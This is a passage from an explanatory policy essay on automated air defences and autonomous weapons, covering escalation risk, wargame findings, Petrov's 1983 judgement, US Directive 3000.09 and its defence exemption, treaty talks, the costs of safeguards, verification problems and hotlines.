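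Suppose one side fires a single weapon in a border incident, and both sides' systems automatically answer every attack with 1.5 times as many weapons. Each response takes two minutes, and the leaders need 20 minutes to understand what is happening and call a halt. By then there have been ten responses, the last with about 58 weapons. If people have to approve each response, so that each takes ten minutes instead, there are only two responses in that time, and the second uses about two weapons.

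An incident dies out at any speed if each response is half the size of the attack it answers, much as an arms race does in Richardson's model when the reaction terms are small. Faster responses are therefore dangerous mainly where the rules already call for a response larger than the attack.

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and American share prices plunged within minutes before recovering most of the loss. An automatic five-second pause in a key futures market helped stop the fall. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, called the military equivalent a "flash war". He said stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can impose a similar pause in a war.

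Physical limits make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, whereas a missile takes minutes to arrive and a launcher soon runs out. In the example above, a side with only 20 weapons ready would have stopped at the seventh response. Cyberattacks have fewer such limits, which is partly why Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption there. But a flash war would be worse than a flash crash, because nobody can reverse a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel trades, and two enemies have no shared authority that could impose a pause.

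Scharre thinks a battlefield too fast for people is decades away, if it ever comes. So far, he says, militaries have seldom used the automatic modes of their air defences in combat. A RAND commentary, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), warns that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on the debate about military AI.

CNAS's other concern applies to machines at any speed. A human commander can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can depart from an order that no longer makes sense. CNAS wrote in 2021 that no AI system could understand such guidance. Large language models have since weakened that claim, but it still holds for air defences that follow programmed rules. A government that puts such a system on automatic during a crisis commits itself in advance to responses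 it might not choose at the time.

### What wargames have found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict between states with AI and autonomous forces. Human players made each country's decisions, including how much autonomy to give its weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

The players also changed the autonomy settings during the conflict to signal resolve. This gives states a reason besides speed to remove people from decisions, because a threat to retaliate is more believable if nobody has to approve the retaliation. But the signal works only if the other side notices the setting and understands it, and a misunderstanding could start the fighting that the signal was meant to prevent.

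RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempt to de-escalate. If an enemy turns its aircraft back as a concession, a commander might hold fire in return, but a programmed defence will do so only if its rules include that response. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, points out in its discussion of the RAND game that people will have to deter machines and machines will have to deter each other.

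RAND's researchers described their study as exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. A single wargame can show how a sequence of events might happen, but not how often it would. The same players might also have escalated with slower, crewed forces, so the result does not separate the effect of speed from those of the scenario and the players.

Later that year RAND ran two smaller experiments. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles, and vehicles whose AI gave their crews a better picture of the battle. The games pitted companies of American and Russian troops against each other to test which combat vehicles fight better. They included no national leaders who could widen or end the war,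 so they provide little evidence about escalation between states.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises wider fears in the field, including "flash wars" and planners who trust opaque recommendations. It also discusses the possibility that AI will change how states see the balance of power. In that case, a government might escalate because it wrongly believed it was ahead or falling behind, even if people made every decision slowly.

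### Petrov's judgement

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, who might have retaliated. He correctly judged that the alarm was false, partly from a feeling he could not explain and partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles.

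His reasoning about the number of missiles was sound. Suppose the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and the system gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. On those figures alone, an alarm would have about a 9 per cent chance of being real. But suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while every false alarm shows only a few. The chance that the alarm is real then falls to about 0.1 per cent. (These probabilities are invented, but the direction of the result does not depend on them.)

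A computer could make the same calculation if somebody had thought to include the size of the attack. Scharre objects that nobody has data from a real surprise nuclear attack to train or test such a program. Existing data can also mislead. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, an intelligence system meant to predict a surprise American attack from indicators such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to file reports, so they fed it worthless information. James Johnson, a researcher on nuclear security, argues that AI tools for strategic decisions would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they would replace human intuition, empathy and critical thinking.

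Petrov is a single case, and people remember him because he was right. Another officer might have passed the alarm to his superiors, and human hesitation has also been fatal, as it was on the USS Stark. Petrov's case is most relevant when acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic and waiting a few minutes would leave other options open. Both conditions apply to nuclear retaliation, whereas a crew with a drone six seconds away has no time to reconsider and risks much less by firing on a false alarm.

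### When shooting down a weapon does not escalate

The main reply to the escalation argument rests on this difference. An interceptor that destroys a Shahed over Kyiv harms no people or property in Russia. Russia loses a drone that was going to destroy itself anyway, so the interception gives it little new reason to retaliate. In the border incident example, the chain of responses would end there.

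A defence that works can also give leaders time. Intercepting a missile before it destroys a housing block reduces the pressure on a government to retaliate at once, so ministers can wait for better information. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of Iran's salvo in April 2024, and Israel answered within a week with a limited strike. Nobody knows what Israel would have done if many people had died, and the two countries were at war 14 months later anyway. Still, automating interception may help people keep control of the much more dangerous decision whether to strike back.

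The answer also depends on whether the two sides are already at war. Ukraine and Russia are fighting a full-scale war, so a faster interceptor over a Ukrainian city is unlikely to start a larger one. CNAS is more worried about crises before a war, in places such as the South China Sea, where rival forces meet regularly and neither government has decided to fight.

In a crisis, an automated defence can cause escalation by firing on a crewed aircraft. A pilot who strays off course or flies close to test the other side's reactions may look like an attacker, and if he is shot down and killed, his government may feel obliged to respond. Such mistakes don't always lead to a wider war, and the United States' shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 did not. But Iran's leaders were able to decide how to respond, and an automatic response would have denied them that choice.

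The reply also fails if detecting an attack automatically triggers a strike on its source. A radar that follows a rocket can often calculate its launch point as well as where it will land. Intercepting the rocket is defensive, but firing a missile at the launch point is an attack on somebody's territory, and the launcher may be beside a school or have already driven away. The danger is greater if there was no rocket, because a false track like the one over Iraq in 2003 could then trigger a strike on a country that had fired nothing.

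Interceptors in orbit, which the United States is considering for Golden Dome, would leave little time for decisions and would act close to a rival's territory. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and detection and the interceptor's flight would use up much of that time. A rocket carrying a satellite also burns its engines for several minutes. If the defence mistook one for a missile, it could destroy another country's spacecraft in peacetime before any national leader had heard about the launch.

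## Which rules and design choices could hold under competition?

The main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy does not prohibit such weapons, although a number of news reports have said it does. The directive requires senior officials to approve some of them, but it exempts most air defences.

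### Directive 3000.09 and its exemption for defences

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised text, sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Category | Place of the human | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Interceptor drone that homes in on a Shahed its pilot has picked |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Patriot in automatic mode |
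| Autonomous without supervision | Out of the loop | Russia's V2U attack drone, reportedly |

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets, time the shot and steer the interceptor, as long as an operator chooses what to attack. The operator may choose a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole type of aircraft. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the boundary is unclear, giving the example of a tank formation that scatters before the drones sent to attack it arrive. If a wave of Shahed drones splits up, it is similarly uncertain whether one approval still covers each of them.

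All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition, and in 2016 American diplomats described it as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. It does not require a human in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can meet the requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

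A US autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before troops receive it. Three officials must agree each time, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to bystanders, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, change substantially. Such a rule could require frequent reviews in Ukraine, where Russia keeps changing its drones.

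Most air defences are exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets" in local defence of a crewed ship or an occupied base against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack contains more simultaneous threats than the defence can engage. The exemption probably exists because a crew facing dozens of missiles has no time to approve each shot. Exempt weapons still need a legal review and realistic tests. But the restriction to materiel targets gives civilians little protection, because in military usage "materiel" includes aircraft, even those with people on board.

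The exemption has changed since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the weapon may defend | Crewed bases and platforms | Crewed bases and platforms; deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same for crewed sites; no such condition for uncrewed vehicles |
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel only |
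| Where the weapon may be | At the base or on board the platform | Also elsewhere, connected by a network |
| Uncrewed platform loses its link | Semi-autonomous weapon must not select new targets | No separate rule, but a weapon with an autonomous mode no longer counts as semi-autonomous |
| Urgent waiver | Could not remove the legal review | Can remove the review's own legal check, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |

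Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled requests for review, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new directive did not change the approval requirements. Senior reviewers still made the final decision, but fewer weapons now needed their approval.

The case for the exemption is weaker for an uncrewed boat, since no sailor dies if a missile hits it. The boat can also carry its defensive gun close to another country's ships, while a base's defences stay near the base. Golden Dome's proposed orbital interceptors might still need senior review if they selected their own targets, because protecting a continent is hard to describe as local defence.

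The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. According to AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, a later law requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, explaining the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of military AI, but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable.

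It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Just Security described the update as pending in July. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covered the department's plans for autonomous weapons in December without mentioning a new version. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. However, the committees may not publish the notice. The 2023 version is therefore the latest confirmed text.

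Outsiders disagreed about what the update should do. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition cover targeting software as well as the weapons it commands. This would matter for a program that divides incoming drones among many launchers, because the program chooses the targets that the launchers fire at.

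CSIS also argues that the United States must experiment faster because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". But earlier in the same paper, it says that nobody has fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest. The evidence that the United States is behind is therefore weaker than the call for speed suggests.

Suppliers are unlikely to impose lasting limits of their own. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Trump's memorandum now directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on.

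### What a treaty might add

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, including one from 1995 that bans blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument, according to Anews, a Turkish outlet. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

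UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before.

Supporters of a treaty want to keep people responsible for decisions to use force and to rule out weapons whose effects nobody can predict. A treaty could also help with the prisoner's dilemma, because a state gives up less by accepting a limit if its rivals accept it too.

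Opponents of a treaty, who have included the United States and Russia, argue that the existing law of war already applies to these weapons. That law requires commanders to take precautions against harming civilians, but it does not specify how long a defence may operate automatically or how its makers must test it. Opponents also fear that a treaty would restrain only the states that obey it. Trump's memorandum reflects this fear by accusing America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

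The convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

In 2021 the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricting the rest. This would not ban air defences as a class. The weapons still allowed could attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time, area and scale, and only where no civilians are present. A person would have to be able to intervene.

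A ship's gun firing at missiles on the open sea would easily meet these conditions, but a Patriot battery near a busy airport might not. A learned engagement policy may have hidden weaknesses like those of the Go programs, so it could fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons, depending on how the treaty defined "unpredictable".

### What each safeguard does and costs

Limits on area, time and target type reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. If two civil aircraft an hour cross a battery's zone and the software labels one in 1,000 as hostile, a battery that is always in automatic mode will wrongly engage about 1.4 aircraft in 30 days. Using automatic mode for only two hours a day, during raids, reduces the figure to 0.12. The crew then needs good warning of attacks, because an attacker who learns the hours will come at another time.

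Narrower target criteria work in the same way, and might have prevented the Tornado shootdown in 2003. But a new weapon may fall outside them. For example, a gun whose speed limits suit only propeller-driven drones would not engage a jet-powered one. Someone therefore has to update the criteria as the enemy's weapons change.

Where airliners fly, a wrongful shot would do more harm, so the defence should require more certainty before firing. The attacker can exploit this by sending more drones through airliner corridors. Suppose 30 per cent of drones get through in a corridor and 10 per cent get through elsewhere. If the attacker sends a tenth of its drones through the corridor, 12 per cent get through overall, but if it sends them all that way, 30 per cent do. Closing the airspace means cancelling flights, but it removes the need for the extra certainty. Ukraine closed its airspace when Russia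 invaded in 2022, whereas Iran left Tehran's open on the night its forces shot down Flight 752.

Holding interceptors in reserve means accepting more damage today for protection later. In the earlier example with three interceptors, keeping one back adds 2.1 units of damage today and prevents 7 if a second attack comes, so it is worthwhile if a second attack is more than 30 per cent likely. Israel's rationing in 2025 shows that a government will accept this trade-off under fire, but not that it held back the right number. The size of the reserve has to stay secret, because an attacker who knows it can work out how many weapons will exhaust the interceptors available for use today.

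Randomised allocation, as in the two-site game, prevents an attacker from always striking the undefended site. It suits the positions of batteries and the routes of patrols, but not the decision to fire. The evidence comes from calculations such as Strauch's, not from combat. Moving batteries takes them out of action for a while. A commander should record the odds and the result of each draw, so that an inquiry can tell a deliberate gamble from neglect.

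Human review helps most when people concentrate on the ambiguous tracks. Suppose ten out of 100 tracks are ambiguous, and each of those ten has an 80 per cent chance of being hostile. A hostile track that gets through does 10 units of harm, shooting at a harmless one does 90, and every shot hits.

| Rule for the ten ambiguous tracks | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Fire at all of them | 180 |
| Hold fire on all of them | 80 |
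| Fire only if a reviewer with separate information, right 95 per cent of the time, agrees | 13 |

Reviewing these ten tracks at ten seconds each takes under two minutes, compared with nearly 17 minutes for all 100. An attacker can overload the reviewer by making more tracks look ambiguous, for instance with decoys. The crew must also decide in advance whether the defence fires or holds if nobody answers in time.

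Testing against adaptive opponents means letting a team study the defence and change its attacks after each attempt. If a defence passes 300 random trials without a failure, its makers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one such trial in 100. But they learn little about how it would perform against an enemy who searches for the one flight path that works. The Go experiments are the best evidence for adaptive testing, since newly trained attackers found weaknesses that earlier fixes had missed.

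Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but it gives much of the oversight to the test office that Hegseth ordered cut. Testing against adaptive adversaries also takes time, and the results would be valuable to an enemy.

Logs should record what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, which mode the system was in and what the operator did. Investigators used recorded data from the Vincennes to correct the crew's account of the airliner's path. Storing logs costs little, but an enemy can learn from captured logs, and crews may resist a record that could incriminate them. The directive requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not specify what a log must contain or who outside the military may read it.

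### Which safeguards would a state adopt alone?

If a safeguard reduces a state's military effectiveness by 2 points but prevents friendly fire losses worth 5, the state gains 3 points by adopting it, whatever its rival does. Another safeguard might reduce the adopter's effectiveness by 6 points, prevent losses worth 2 and benefit the rival by 5. A state that adopts this one alone loses 4 points, but if both adopt it, each gains 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement needs some way of detecting cheating.

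| Safeguard | What the state gains by itself | Does it need the rival to reciprocate? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and targets | Less friendly fire | No, if the crew can adjust them quickly |
| Interceptor reserve | Protection against later attacks | No |
| Randomised allocation | No predictable gap | No |
| Tests against adaptive opponents | Finds weaknesses before the enemy does | Usually not, but long tests delay the weapon |
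| Logs | Faster correction of faults | No |
| Review of ambiguous tracks | Fewer mistakes | No, while reviewers have time |
| Higher thresholds near airliners | Protects its own travellers | Partly, because a rival can exploit the corridor |
| Human approval of every shot in a mass attack | Little | Yes |
| Ban on learned engagement policies | Avoids some hidden weaknesses | Yes, if those policies perform better |

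This sorting is a matter of judgement, and some entries would change with the situation. A state that expects no attack for years has time for long tests whatever its rival does, but one under nightly bombardment may need to deploy sooner.

Safeguards that serve the state can fail if the officials who must pay for them do not share the benefit. Better identification equipment would have protected American pilots even if no other country had adopted it, yet the Defense Science Board found that nobody had fixed known faults before the Patriot shootings. The same problem may affect the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Its approved mission, which Vincent quotes, includes "winning the cost exchange", and a commander can improve that exchange by skipping tests that nobody tracks.

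Harm to outsiders is harder to prevent. Suppose a safeguard has drawbacks of 3 and benefits of 1 for each state, and protects foreign passengers from harm worth 10. Neither state wants it, and a bargain between the two would not help. The passengers' governments would have to make the safeguard worthwhile for the states, for example by demanding compensation or by keeping their airlines away.

### Why software limits are hard to verify

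An inspector can count missile silos from a satellite, but a Patriot looks the same whether or not a person approves each shot, so a state could comply with a treaty during an inspection and change the setting afterwards. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

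An inspector who read the software would still need proof that every fielded weapon ran the same version, and the inspection would show a rival exactly how the owner's defence chooses targets. A state could instead deposit a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and reveal the program only after an accident. Inspectors could then check that this was the program the state had declared, but not that the weapon had been running it.

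Watching a weapon in use is also an unreliable way to tell whether a person approves each attack. A UN report in 2021 raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked in Libya without a link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. A defence that responds to 50 simultaneous threats within a second is clearly not waiting for human approval, but a slower one may not be either, because a programmer can add a delay.

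Even verification within one country is limited. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through senior review. Its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still largely unwilling to share information. Congress has more access than the public because the law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, but a foreign rival has no such access.

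### Hotlines and shared rules of conduct

States can instead agree on behaviour that the other side can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which barred their warships from simulating attacks on each other and required them to signal their intentions when operating close together. A captain could tell whether the other ship had broken these rules without inspecting anything on board. American and Soviet ships still collided in the Black Sea in 1988, but under the agreement officers from the two navies met regularly to discuss breaches.

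CNAS has proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. For air defence, it could require states to announce zones where their defences operate automatically, keep armed drones a certain distance from foreign ships, and broadcast a warning before firing at an unidentified aircraft in peacetime. A state might accept such rules partly because they reduce the risk to its own pilots. During a war, announcing the zones would help the attacker, so neither side would be likely to do it.

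A hotline can help leaders limit the damage after something has gone wrong. In the border incident described earlier, the automatic responses had grown to about 58 weapons when leaders stopped them after 20 minutes. If a hotline let them stop after six minutes, the latest response would use only three or four. A hotline call would not save an airliner once a missile was on its way. A direct line between air traffic controllers can help before a missile is fired, and the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people.

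The other side also has to believe the caller. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down Flight 752, and a government that does this will find it harder to convince a rival that its next mistake was an accident. Releasing the radar record and the operator's commands would make an explanation more credible, so states have another reason to keep logs that an outside investigator can read.
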